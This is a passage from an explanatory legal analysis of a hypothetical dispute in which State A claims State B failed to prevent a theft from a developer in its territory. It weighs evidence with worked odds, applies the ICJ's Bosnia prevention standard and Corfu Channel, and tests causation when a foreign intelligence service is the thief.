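B could also refuse to comment and accept the tactical risk that Just Security describes. The risk is moderate here because the paragraph contains no name, date or document that B would have to explain.

A's intelligence may also come from the same source as the public evidence. Suppose the newspaper's source was the auditor, so the public evidence puts the odds that the government knew at 2 to 1, and a judge would find the intelligence 5 times as likely if the government knew as if it didn't. If the intelligence is independent of the public evidence, the odds rise to 10 to 1, or about 91%. But if A's agent also heard the story from the auditor, the odds stay at 2 to 1. The judges cannot tell which figure is closer because A has withheld the source, so they would be right to give the intelligence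 much less weight than A's own analysts do.

Even if the court accepted the summary in full, it would know only that officials discussed "weaknesses", not whether they had heard about the contractor's account. An inspection prompted by that discussion might well have found the account before 18 June, but A would be asking the judges to assume this. In file two, by contrast, A had told B exactly what to close.

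### Comparing the warning with the summary

| What A must prove | File one: public evidence | File two: with the acknowledged note | File three: with the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from a developer in B | Met | Met | Met |
| B knew or should have known | Actual knowledge fails, constructive knowledge is arguable | Met | Met only if the court trusts the summary |
| B could act and did not take reasonable steps | Inaction proved, breach doubtful | Met | Depends on the finding about knowledge |
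| Harm followed, and B's failure caused it | Harm proved, link to B weak | Probably met, amount disputed | Harm proved, link to B uncertain |

File two is probably the strongest of the three because B cannot contest its own receipt for the note, whereas it can contest every point of an unsourced summary. This holds even though the note contains no secrets and a junior diplomat could have delivered it. The summary would be stronger evidence than the note only in unusual circumstances, for example if the note had been vague and a leaked agenda later confirmed the meeting.

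If A had both the note and the summary, it might be wiser to file only the note. The summary would help if B claimed that nobody in the ministry had read the warning. But B's agencies could not deny knowing about it so easily after a formal acknowledgement, and filing the summary would put an agent at risk to prove something A had nearly proved already. The summary might also be easier for B's lawyers to attack than the receipt.

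### If the thief is a foreign intelligence service

In a variation that changes one fact, the thief is the intelligence service of a third country, State C, instead of a criminal group. The service uses the same contractor's account and later attacks the same hospitals. B argues that no reasonable measure would have stopped it, because a capable service that found the account closed would have bribed an engineer or found another way in.

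That argument does not excuse B's breach if the court follows Bosnia's case. In paragraph 430 of its judgment, the International Court of Justice held it irrelevant whether a state claims, or even proves, that all the means reasonably at its disposal would have failed. A state must try, and is responsible if it manifestly failed to take measures within its power that "might have contributed" to preventing the event. The judges added that several states acting together might succeed where one could not. B would object that the judges limited this rule to the Genocide Convention.

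With file two, A should therefore define B's failure narrowly, as leaving a known account open for 74 days. If A instead accuses B of not making the developer secure against a foreign intelligence service, B can reply that nobody knew how to do that. The thief's skill is a much weaker answer to the narrower claim. B's defence would be stronger if the service had used another route, such as a compromised chip, because closing the account could not then have helped to stop it.

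The defence is much stronger on compensation. Like Bosnia, A would need to show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the failure and the harm. It would therefore have to prove that closing the account would have kept State C out altogether.

To see why that is difficult, suppose, again with invented numbers, that the service has four independent ways in, each with a 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Closing the contractor's account leaves three, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. B's inaction made the theft slightly more likely, but the theft would very probably have happened anyway. The criminal group, by contrast, had only one way in that worked.

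A might then win only a declaration that B had broken its duty, which is all Bosnia received for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide. The declaration would have some political value, but A would get no compensation for the hospitals.

If B learned of the theft in July, A could also claim that B should have warned other states. For this claim, A would have to prove that a warning would have reached the hospitals in time for them to protect themselves, but not that anyone could have kept State C out. *The Corfu Channel Case* supports this claim, since Albania's fault was also a failure to warn. But A would also have to prove when B learned of the theft, and its note of 3 April is not evidence of that.
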